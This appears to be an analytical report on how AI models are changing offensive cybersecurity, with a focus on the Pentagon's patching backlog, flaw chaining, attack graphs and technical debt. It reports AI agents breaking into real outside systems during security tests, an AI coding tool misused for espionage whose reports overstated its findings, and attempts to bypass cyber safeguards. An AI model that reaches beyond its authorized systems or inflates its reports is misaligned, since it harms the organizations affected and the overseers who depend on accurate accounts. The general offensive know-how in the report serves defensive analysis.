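Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run network. No human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because the feature did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the range's router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help from them.

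The range was also harder to attack than an old network because it was small and newly built, without the forgotten accounts and outdated equipment that accumulate over decades. Its patches dated from before September 2026, so it lacked the record batches of fixes that followed, but so would an organization that defers maintenance. The result shows that a cheap automated attacker can defeat a carefully designed network if nobody responds, but it does not show how the models would fare against Pentagon systems, which have people watching them.

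Tests on real products show clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, tested whether models could find zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" threshold in the company's safety policy. A model reaches that threshold if it can, without human help, build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

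### The race after a patch

Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to see which lines the maker changed, and so where to look for the flaw. If the new version checks the length of a message and the old one did not, the flaw is almost certainly the missing check. The attacker still has to build a working exploit, but no longer has to search the whole program. Childs pointed to using AI for this comparison when he discussed Microsoft's November patch.

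People who find a flaw usually wait about 45 days after a patch is released before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. The delay protects users much less if an AI agent can work out the same details from the patch in a day or two.

For a flaw that attackers did not know about beforehand, the length of the danger is simple to calculate:

Days of exposure = day the owner installs the patch − day a working exploit exists

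Both dates count from the patch's release, and the exposure is zero if the owner installs the patch first. The table shows what happens when attackers cut the time they need from 25 days to two.

| Patch installed on | Exposure if the exploit is ready on day 25 | Exposure if the exploit is ready on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0 days | 0 days |
| Day 7 | 0 days | 5 days |
| Day 30 | 5 days | 28 days |
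| Day 90 | 65 days | 88 days |

Faster attacks make the most difference to organizations that used to patch just soon enough. An owner who installs patches on day 30 goes from five days of exposure to 28, and would have to finish patching by day 7 to get back to five. An owner who takes 90 days was already exposed for more than two months, so faster attacks lengthen that exposure by only about a third.

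A large organization rarely installs a patch everywhere on the same day, which makes the change worse. Suppose it has 10,000 machines and patches them at a steady pace, finishing on day 30. If attackers have an exploit on day 25, about 1,700 machines are still unpatched, compared with about 9,300 if they have one on day 2. The total time machines remain unpatched once an exploit exists is about 4,200 machine-days for the slower attackers and 131,000 for the faster ones, roughly 31 times as many. The order of patching then matters a great deal, because the machines patched first may never be exposed.

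Attackers were already getting faster before the current AI models existed. Google's security company Mandiant found that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and five days in 2023. These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, a small share of all flaws, but they suggest that a 30-day patching schedule was too slow for the most attractive targets well before Stanton spoke.

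AI could shorten the time further and, perhaps more importantly, let attackers build exploits for many flaws they would once have ignored. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### What attackers have done with AI

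Laboratory results show what a model can do when its testers want it to succeed. But attackers may lack access to the best models, run into safeguards, or find that a stolen password works just as well as using AI.

Anthropic published the first detailed account of a largely automated espionage campaign in November 2025. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each attack. The tool's reports overstated its findings and sometimes included login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check the results.

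Anthropic could reconstruct that campaign because the attackers used its service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and an attacker who does so leaves the developer no record of the activity. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, matched the cyber abilities of an Anthropic model released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautioned that open-weight models might take longer to match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview.

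AI agents also broke into real systems by accident in the summer of 2026. During security tests, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside organizations' systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. DefenseScoop noted that Anthropic disclosed a fourth such incident the day before Stanton's speech. No adversary directed these models, but the incidents showed that agents could get into live systems as well as simulated ones.

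When Stanton spoke, however, there was no public evidence of a wave of attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as late as 3 November, British officials saw no increase in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws.

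Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The two statements can both be true, because many of these attacks did not need a newly discovered flaw. In its statement of 24 November, the agency said that none of the weaknesses attackers were using were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It gave the examples of a forgotten access key and an unprotected connection between programs, either of which might go unnoticed for years until an AI agent finds it in minutes.

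The attackers used agent software built for authorized security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to the NCSC, these tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and learned immediately from failed attempts. They were also noisy, which for now makes them easy to detect. The agency judged that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

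The most prominent of these tools is ARTEX, an open-source program that attackers began misusing within weeks of its release in July 2026. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the program was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count doesn't measure the number of attackers, but it shows that the removal did little to stop the program's spread.

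On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. (A Trump administration executive order directs agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".) The FBI said attackers were using AI for everything from finding targets' weak points to stealing data, and that these attacks moved significantly faster than those run by people. Much of the activity it described involved looking for exposed login pages and trying passwords.

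The FBI did not say how many incidents there were or name any victims. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators.

None of these accounts identifies a US military network as a victim. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had a network outage in November, but officials attributed most of that month's outages to technical faults rather than attacks. The Pentagon might keep a successful intrusion secret, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has happened. Without one, the argument that AI endangers military networks relies on tests and on attacks against other organizations.

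The autumn attacks support Stanton's demand for better maintenance more than his remark about zero-days. If attackers are mostly using old weaknesses, system owners could already have fixed many of them.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Software makers have good reasons to expect to benefit more than attackers in the end. They have the source code, which outsiders often lack, and can scan a program before releasing it. They can also remove a flaw they find from every future copy, while an attacker can use one only until somebody notices. For this reason, Anthropic expects software to become far more secure eventually. It also reported that customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

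AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes how defenders can also use AI to strengthen systems in advance, detect intrusions and automate the response. Programs such as Project Glasswing give selected defenders a head start with models that the public cannot use.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers would still gain more in the short term. An attacker's agent can tell whether an exploit worked, but a defender's agent often has no equivalent test of whether it has made a network safer. An attacker can also try again after a failure, while a faulty patch or firewall rule can shut down the service it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

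The head start may not last, either. A commentary from RUSI, a British defense research institute, cited similar systems from OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group as signs that the ability will spread. It argued that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills and insider access.

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different defenders in mind. Mozilla can find a flaw in Firefox and fix it in the next version. A hospital that uses Firefox doesn't benefit until it installs that version, and in the meantime attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. AI-assisted discovery therefore helps software makers immediately and users who update quickly soon afterward, but it can leave users who update slowly worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

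The Pentagon can scan for flaws, and fix them, in software that it wrote or whose source code it holds. For commercial products, it depends on the maker to issue a patch and on its own 45 areas of operation to install it. The risk is greatest for products that makers no longer support, because attackers can use a patch for the current version to find the same flaw in the old one.

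## How minor flaws combine into a serious intrusion

If Stanton is right that attackers can use AI to chain minor flaws, ranking repairs by severity is unsafe, and some maintenance the Pentagon put off as unimportant mattered more than it seemed. Tests in 2026 show that AI models can chain flaws and carry out long attacks without help. There is much less public evidence of attackers using AI to chain minor flaws.

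### How organizations score flaws

Most organizations rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains. Scores run from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, still widely used, a score below 4.0 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical.

An analyst reaches the basic score by answering eight questions. Four concern how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network, whether it depends on conditions the attacker can't control, whether it requires an account, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Three concern the harm to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data or services. The last asks whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component. If it doesn't, the calculation is roughly:

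Score = ease of attack (up to 3.9) + harm (up to 5.9)

No team can fix every flaw at once, so official deadlines have depended on severity scores. In 2019 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30, but it set no deadline for the rest. A team that applied the same rule to every flaw disclosed in 2025 could have put off fixing almost 60% of them.

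### A chain of three medium flaws

The basic score describes one flaw by itself, which is where chaining causes trouble. Suppose a system has these three flaws:

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network connection | A piece of internal information | 5.3 |
| 2 | A network connection and that information | Limited use of an ordinary account | 4.8 |
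| 3 | An ordinary account | A protected file containing an administrator's password | 5.5 |

All three flaws are rated medium. An attacker who uses them in order starts with only a network connection and ends up as the administrator, and a single flaw with that effect would score 9.8. The second flaw scores low partly because it requires information outsiders don't normally have, but the attacker gets that information from the first. The third scores low because it requires an account and exposes only a file, but the attacker gets the account from the second flaw, and the file contains a password that gives them control.

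CVSS guidance allows analysts to score a chain as if it were one flaw, but somebody has to notice the chain first. That is harder when the flaws are in different products or on different machines. Some links, such as a password that an administrator has reused on two servers, aren't software flaws.

### Attack graphs

An attack graph maps the steps an intruder could take. Each point is a position the intruder could hold, such as an ordinary account on the mail server, and each arrow is a flaw, password or configuration mistake that leads from one position to another. A chain is a route through the graph from outside the network to the target.

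In 1998, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories proposed using such graphs to analyze networks. Defenders and attackers both use BloodHound, a popular tool that draws these graphs for Windows networks. Its developer, SpecterOps, is the security company that Zorz reported had helped AISI build Zero Energy.

The graph can give a very different order of repair from the scores. In this small network, an intruder has to take three steps:

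| Step | Flaws that allow it | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| From the internet to the web server | A or B | 8.1 or 6.5 |
| From the web server to a staff account | C | 4.3 |
| From the staff account to administrator | D or E | 7.8 or 6.7 |

The intruder has two choices for the first step and two for the last, which makes four routes. A team that repairs flaws in order of score would start with A and D, leaving the route through B, C and E open until it also repaired E. Repairing C alone would block all four routes, but C has the lowest score and would come last.

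### How fast the combinations grow

The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of flaws. With *n* flaws there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 sets of three.

| Flaws | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |

Ten times as many flaws give about 105 times as many pairs and 1,152 times as many sets of three. Each set of three can also occur in six orders.

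Almost all of these combinations are useless. The flaws may be on machines that can't reach each other, or the first may not provide what the second needs. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that one flaw provides what another needs. A chain of three flaws needs two such links, so only one ordering in 10,000 works. Twenty flaws have 6,840 orderings and would probably give no working chain, while 200 flaws have about 7.9 million and would give nearly 800. Links between real flaws aren't independent like this, but the example shows why a network can go from having almost no chains to having many as flaws accumulate.

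An attacker only has to work out which flaws lead to which others, not test every set of three. A computer can then trace the routes almost instantly. For 200 flaws, that means judging 39,800 ordered pairs, which would take an expert more than three years of full-time work at ten minutes per pair. In practice, experts use their experience to skip most pairs, so they miss some chains. AI makes each judgment faster, and an attacker can run many copies of an agent at once.

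The same economics apply to attackers' choice of targets. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that attackers had concentrated on finding one difficult flaw in a product with millions of users. They expected language models to make it worthwhile to find thousands of easy flaws in products with only thousands of users. A large organization runs many such products, and each one adds arrows to the organization's attack graph.

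### Chains that AI models have built

The clearest published case of harmless-looking flaws combining is in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two flaws that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD's 1998 code for tracking which parts of a data stream have arrived.

The first flaw was a missing check on where a range of data starts, an omission that is normally harmless. The second would crash the machine, but only if one number passed two tests that seemed to contradict each other. Because of the missing check, an attacker could send a number so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic overflowed and the number passed both tests. Anyone able to connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly.

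The run that found this cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A fairer price is the total for all 1,000 runs, just under $20,000, which also produced several dozen other findings. This was a serious disruption rather than an intrusion, because the flaws gave an attacker no access to data or control of the machine.

Models have also built chains that give control. Mythos Preview combined four flaws into a web browser exploit that escaped two sandboxes, the restricted compartments that browsers and operating systems use to contain damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control. In a separate test, Astra was supposed to exploit known flaws in a browser component, but it found two zero-days and used them in its chain. But flaws in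 browsers and operating systems are often rated high-severity on their own, so these examples support Stanton's point about chaining better than his point about individual flaws being insignificant.

Better support comes from the internet services company Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks, which tested Mythos Preview on their own code. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), both found that the model could chain low-severity flaws into high-severity exploits. This helped them choose which low-severity flaws to fix.

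Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their greatest concern during Anthropic's internal testing was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into small building blocks of an attack and join them into a complete one. The model didn't always succeed. For instance, it found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart but couldn't produce a working exploit from it, though Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw could conceivably form part of a larger attack.

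### Tests of multi-step attacks

Chaining flaws across a network takes longer, because the intruder has to explore each machine before moving to the next. The AI Security Institute (AISI) simulates an attack on a company in The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the model did so in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system.

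*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of successful runs for three OpenAI models on the later Zero Energy range.

| Simulation | Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
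| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | – |

Success rates in long attacks can jump suddenly because the chance of failure accumulates. If every step is equally hard and the model has one try at each:

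Chance of finishing = (chance of completing one step)^(number of steps)

A model with a 90% chance of completing each step finishes a 32-step attack about 3% of the time. At 96% per step it finishes 27% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that does so about half the time. Real agents can also retry failed steps, which further raises their chance of finishing.

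Models scored lower on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks from Irregular. According to Epoch AI's June review, Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs and Mythos Preview completed 29.2%. Irregular later found that GPT-6 Astra did better on the benchmark than GPT-5.6 Sol.

These tests measure how well a model combines steps, regardless of how severe each flaw is. Zero Energy is the most relevant to Stanton's claim because the models had to find their own route.

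### Whether chaining is still only for experts

Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, said AI tools let attackers combine minor software flaws into major breaches, something only elite hackers could do before. "You don't need to be a math genius," he said, according to Raw Story.

History mostly supports the first half of his comparison. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, used four Windows zero-days, and experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. But once an expert has built a chain, other attackers can copy it. In 2021 the researcher Orange Tsai explained how to combine three flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, and criminals were using the method within weeks. With AI, attackers can build a new chain for a particular network without waiting for an expert to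 publish one.

The US research organization RAND has tested whether novices can now do this kind of work. In 2025 it gave people hacking exercises, with chatbots to help them and eight hours to finish. Even those with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder exercises. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, running two publicly available models (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a program got stuck.

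Such exercises have a known solution, which makes them easier than attacking an unfamiliar network. Carlini and colleagues reported a more demanding example, in which Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. But Anthropic had not released that model to the public.

Leiserson's claim therefore depends partly on whether attackers can get access to the most capable models. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra didn't refuse the other 8.5%, although OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring. An attacker with a less capable open-weight model doesn't face those controls, and the RAND result suggests that such a model could still be useful against unpatched systems.

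### What stops a chain

A longer chain gives defenders more chances to notice it. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. An intruder would get through three steps unnoticed 86% of the time, but through 32 steps only 19% of the time. AISI acknowledged in April that its ranges had no active defenders and that it did not penalize models for setting off alerts, so its success rates don't account for this risk of detection.

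Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy, which also had no security team, can't show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or larger budgets might improve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so responding to an alarm the next morning could have been too late.

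Defenders can also stop a chained attack by breaking any one link. In the example with three medium flaws, repairing any of them would be enough, as would moving the administrator's password out of the file. Dividing a network into separate parts can block a link even if the flaw is not repaired. The best reason to doubt that chaining favors attackers is that they need every link to work.

That advantage shrinks when there are many routes, because an agent that finds one step blocked can try another with little effort. RAND's researchers also saw one model continue from where a different model had stopped, which saved time and money. An organization that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may leave some steps in the chain already completed for the next intruder.

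Attackers may not need elaborate new chains of flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in November that AI made it possible to exploit on a large scale flaws that organizations had "tolerated for far too long", Martin reported. Most of the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC described later that month did not require combining flaws in clever ways.

Some indirect evidence suggests that attackers value the kind of flaw that starts a chain. Podcast notes from the software company GRC describe a flaw in Cisco's network management software that only discloses information. Cisco patched it in February 2026, and in late April CISA listed it as exploited. Attackers also used two other flaws in the same product. Leaked information is mostly useful for taking a further step, so it is plausible that attackers chained the flaws, though they could have done so without AI.

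### Better ways to rank repairs

FIRST advises organizations not to treat the basic score as a measure of risk. It also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the world in the next 30 days. Organizations can use these estimates to postpone fixing a severe flaw that attackers are unlikely to exploit and first fix a medium one that they are likely to exploit soon.

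Low probabilities still add up across many flaws. If a network has 200 flaws and each has an independent 1% chance of being exploited, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. EPSS is also trained on past attacks, so it may underrate minor flaws that few attackers used before AI made them easier to exploit. Like CVSS, it scores each flaw separately, so it would not identify C as the flaw to fix first in the earlier example.

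Reachability does address chaining, because assessing it means checking whether an intruder could get to a flaw from a position they might realistically hold, and what they could reach next. A medium-severity flaw between the public website and the payroll system may be more urgent than a critical one on a disconnected test machine, which may be harmless. A team with a good attack graph can look for the smallest set of repairs that blocks every route to its most important systems. It can also have an AI model test which minor flaws combine, as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks did.

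This requires an accurate record of every machine, account and connection, which is difficult for a network as large as the Pentagon's. The network also has 45 areas of operation, and a flaw that matters little to the organization that owns the machine may give an intruder the only route into another organization's systems. An owner who ranks flaws only by their local effects would miss its importance, so DCDC needs a map of the routes that cross boundaries to choose which repairs to order.

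None of these methods fully replaces installing patches. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) points out that security professionals had for years or even decades been recommending everything in the June advice from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four partners. On Windows, installing the month's combined update usually takes less effort than working out which of the flaws it fixes could form a chain. Ranking matters most for systems that administrators have to patch separately or take out of service to patch. If old equipment no longer receives patches, the owner has to break another link in the chain or replace the machine.

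## Why the Pentagon's networks fell behind on maintenance

Testimony and audits support Stanton's claim that the department has deferred maintenance for decades, although it also made several large upgrades in that time. Tight budgets are one cause, but fragmented networks, slow approvals and long-lived weapons would probably have caused delays even with more money.

### How technical debt grows

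Technical debt is the accumulated cost and risk of upgrades and repairs that an organization has put off. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with borrowing in 1992. Skipping an upgrade saves money now, but it leads to extra work and exposure to attack, which are like interest on a loan, and the organization still has to do the upgrade.

Suppose a supply office skips an operating system upgrade because its stock-control program works well on the old version. A few years later the maker ends support for that version, so new flaws go unpatched. The next release of the office's database won't run on the old operating system, so the office keeps its old database, which eventually loses support too. By then the current operating system needs a newer server, and the people who wrote the stock-control program have retired. The office now has to replace four components at once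 instead of one, and nobody on the staff knows how they fit together.

Some vendors sell patches for old products after ordinary support ends, but delaying an upgrade this way can get more expensive each year. When Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025, it offered businesses another year of security updates for $61 per computer, with the price doubling in each of the next two years. An organization that kept 100,000 computers on Windows 10 for all three years would pay $42.7 million at list price and would still have to upgrade them. In 2015, the US Navy paid Microsoft about $9 million to keep patching Windows XP and other outdated products on roughly 100,000 workstations, more than a year after public support for XP had ended.

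Interest payments also leave less money for replacements. Suppose 100 systems wear out each year and the budget covers 90 replacements. Keeping an overdue system running costs a fifth as much per year as replacing it, and the money comes from the same budget:

Overdue at the end of the year = 1.2 × overdue at the start + 10

| Year | Overdue at the start | Systems replaced | Overdue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
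| 1 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 88 | 22 |
| 5 | 54 | 79 | 74 |
| 10 | 208 | 48 | 260 |

By the tenth year, a 10% shortfall has cut the number of replacements almost in half. If the organization restored the missing 10% in year 11, it would have money for 100 replacements but would spend the equivalent of 52 on keeping overdue systems running. It would need money for 152 to stop the backlog from growing. Ending the deferral, as Stanton demands, could therefore cost the department much more each year than it saved each year by deferring.

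The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has estimated that about 80% of federal spending on information technology (IT) goes to running and maintaining existing systems. That leaves about 20% for everything else, including replacing old systems. The estimate covers every agency and includes the ordinary costs of healthy systems, so it doesn't measure technical debt.

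### Competition for money

Senator Rounds told the March hearing that using IT budgets as a "bill payer" had produced "a technical debt problem of historic proportions" in both hardware and software. Jacky Rosen, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also raised the backlog. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, listed reducing the debt among her goals. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, none of them put a dollar figure on it in the open session, and neither did Stanton.

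Michael Horowitz, who directs the defense program at the Council on Foreign Relations and held a senior Pentagon policy post under President Biden, gave a similar explanation. According to Raw Story, he said the department had long treated network security as an afterthought and moved money to higher-profile projects. He called modernizing the networks "a pretty urgent priority" and warned that adversaries could exploit their weaknesses to steal military data and disrupt US defenses. Horowitz and Rounds both know the department's budget process well, but neither identified specific transfers of money in these remarks.

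The pattern is plausible because maintenance is easy to cut. Keeping a server for another year usually makes no noticeable difference that year, while buying one fewer aircraft leaves a visible gap and draws complaints from the member of Congress whose district builds it. Congress shares the responsibility because it sets the final budget. When lawmakers miss the deadline, they usually extend the previous year's funding under rules that generally prevent agencies from starting new projects. The administration can also cause delays. Rosen complained in March that the president's 2027 budget request was already almost two months late.

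The published totals don't show how much the department spends on upkeep. It requested $13.5 billion for "cyberspace activities" in fiscal year 2024 and $14.5 billion in 2025, but that category includes offensive operations and research. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) gives a narrower figure, the $10.9 billion the department planned to spend on 24 major business programs from fiscal year 2023 through 2025, or about $3.6 billion a year.

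Budget cuts explain why some upgrades never started, but funded programs also ran late. GAO (2025) wrote in a blog post about the assessment that several of the department's IT efforts had large cost increases and were at least a year behind schedule.

### Thousands of networks and incomplete inventories

The department's networks developed under separate owners, who bought different products and configured them differently. A patch that works on one network may disrupt another, so each owner has to test it. An upgrade completed by one service may not improve the others' networks.

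Rosen said it was useful for each service and agency to have its own chief information officer, who could tailor technology and policy to its needs. Davies told her that the organizations varied in competence. Rosen also described cloud contracts "everywhere", with approvals granted at different points, and said a unified marketplace would show Stanton's staff where all the department's cloud computing was.

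Stanton's staff need that information because nobody can patch a machine they don't know they have. In early 2024, attackers were exploiting flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that lets employees reach an internal network from outside. CISA told federal civilian agencies to disconnect it. DCDC, under its old name, issued its own orders to the military's 45 areas of operation. The Pentagon's inspector general later checked how five of them had responded (DoD OIG, 2025).

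At least one organization wrongly told the command that it had no such devices. Some of its officials learned of the orders independently but still missed the devices, because the inventory listed them under Juniper, which had sold off the product line in 2014. The records were nearly a decade out of date. The organization kept using the devices, and the command eventually approved a plan that let it do so until it could replace them.

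The inspector general withheld the organization's name and many details, so outsiders can't judge how serious the exposure was. But the case shows a limit on DCDC's power to give orders across the whole network. The command relied on each organization to report which machines the order covered, and a wrong name in a spreadsheet caused the order to fail.

### Slow security approvals

Before a system can run on a Pentagon network, an official has to accept its risks in writing, a decision called an authority to operate. The system's owner first works out how sensitive its data is and which protections it needs, then installs those protections. Assessors test them and report any remaining weaknesses, and the official uses that report to decide whether the system can operate.

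The approval process is meant to keep unsafe software off the network, but it can also leave old software in place. The version in use is already approved, while a major upgrade may need a new assessment, so an owner with a small staff and a working system has a reason to put off upgrading.

In principle, one part of the department can reuse another's assessment of the same software. Davies told senators this was very difficult in practice because the approval framework was "broken", "fragmented" and "static". She said each assessment captured only one moment, and she wanted automated checks to keep the information current. Rounds complained that companies could develop and deploy software within minutes, hours or days, but the department's procedures for buying and certifying it could not keep up.

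Rosen replied that moving faster is also risky, because bad code could spread across the department's systems before anyone caught it. Davies agreed and said that scanning and reviewing code automatically would help. They did not settle how much of the delay comes from useful testing and how much from repeated paperwork. Cutting the paperwork would shorten the wait with little loss of safety, but with less testing, the fixes for old flaws could introduce new ones.

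Patches can be delayed in the same way. DoW OIG (2026), the inspector general's office under its new name, described how a backlog builds up when staff miss tests, defer approvals and install patches unevenly.

### Systems that are always in use

A company can often restart its servers overnight or on a weekend, but US forces operate around the world at all hours. Stanton told the senators that units always have a primary way to communicate and three backups, and that they never depend on a single undersea cable.

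Spare routes should make maintenance easier because operators can upgrade one while traffic uses another. In wartime, though, commanders need the spares in case the enemy cuts the main route. Peacetime is therefore the best time for maintenance, although delaying it also seems least dangerous then.

The hearing included a recent example of how hard it is to remove technology that forces are using. On 6 March, Davies signed a memo ordering the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, after the secretary of defense designated the company a supply-chain risk. When Senator Jack Reed asked her 18 days later whether forces were using Anthropic's Claude in operations against Iran, she said that use of the system was "active right now". She explained that the 180 days and a process for exceptions were meant to avoid interfering with military operations. She also said the department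 had designed its data systems to work with several companies' AI models, which should make this replacement easier than most.

Weapons are harder still to update. A warship or aircraft may serve for decades, and its software was often written for one particular computer. Changing the software or the computer may mean testing the weapon again, and a ship may have to wait for its next scheduled shipyard visit. Until 2019, an Air Force system for sending messages to nuclear forces stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. Such equipment can be hard to attack because it has no connection to the internet, so age alone is a poor measure of its exposure. The danger rises when somebody connects an old system to a modern network that its designers never planned for.

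GAO reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had found cybersecurity flaws that could threaten the mission in nearly all the weapon systems in development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people gained access to a system within an hour and full control within a day. In another case, the people responsible for a weapon had fixed only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment.

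That report is now eight years old. The weapons in it were new designs, so age can't explain their flaws. The report is stronger evidence that the department neglected security when designing weapons than that it neglected their upkeep, although the 19 uncorrected flaws support both conclusions. The department was still working on the problem in December 2026, when *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reported a push to secure legacy hardware. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power supplies.

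### What recent audits found

Coverage of Stanton's warning relied on GAO's 2025 review of 24 Pentagon IT programs for independent evidence. Raw Story reported that two of the programs had no cybersecurity risk strategy and that four lacked plans for stronger defenses. Both numbers are correct, but Raw Story didn't explain that all 24 were business programs, which handle areas such as personnel, finance, health care and logistics. The review did not cover weapons or the communications network that DISA runs.

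The four programs lacked plans to adopt zero trust by the department's 2027 deadline. Zero trust is a design that checks every user, device and request, even inside the network. The number of programs without a cybersecurity strategy had fallen. Defense One's *Several Pentagon IT programs still lack a cyber strategy, watchdog finds* (2024) reports six in GAO's 2023 assessment, although the set of programs changes from year to year. The department had required such strategies for about a decade. A missing strategy is weak evidence about a system's condition, because a program can write a good plan and leave its servers unpatched.

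The inspector general's work bears more directly on maintenance. On 29 June 2026, DoW OIG summarized 12 reports, issued since March 2019, that dealt with finding and fixing flaws. They included 41 recommendations on the subject, and the department had carried out 35 of them. The weaknesses kept recurring in different organizations:

- The Air Force did not always fix critical flaws.
- Contractors holding military research did not find and fix flaws promptly, even though their contracts required it.
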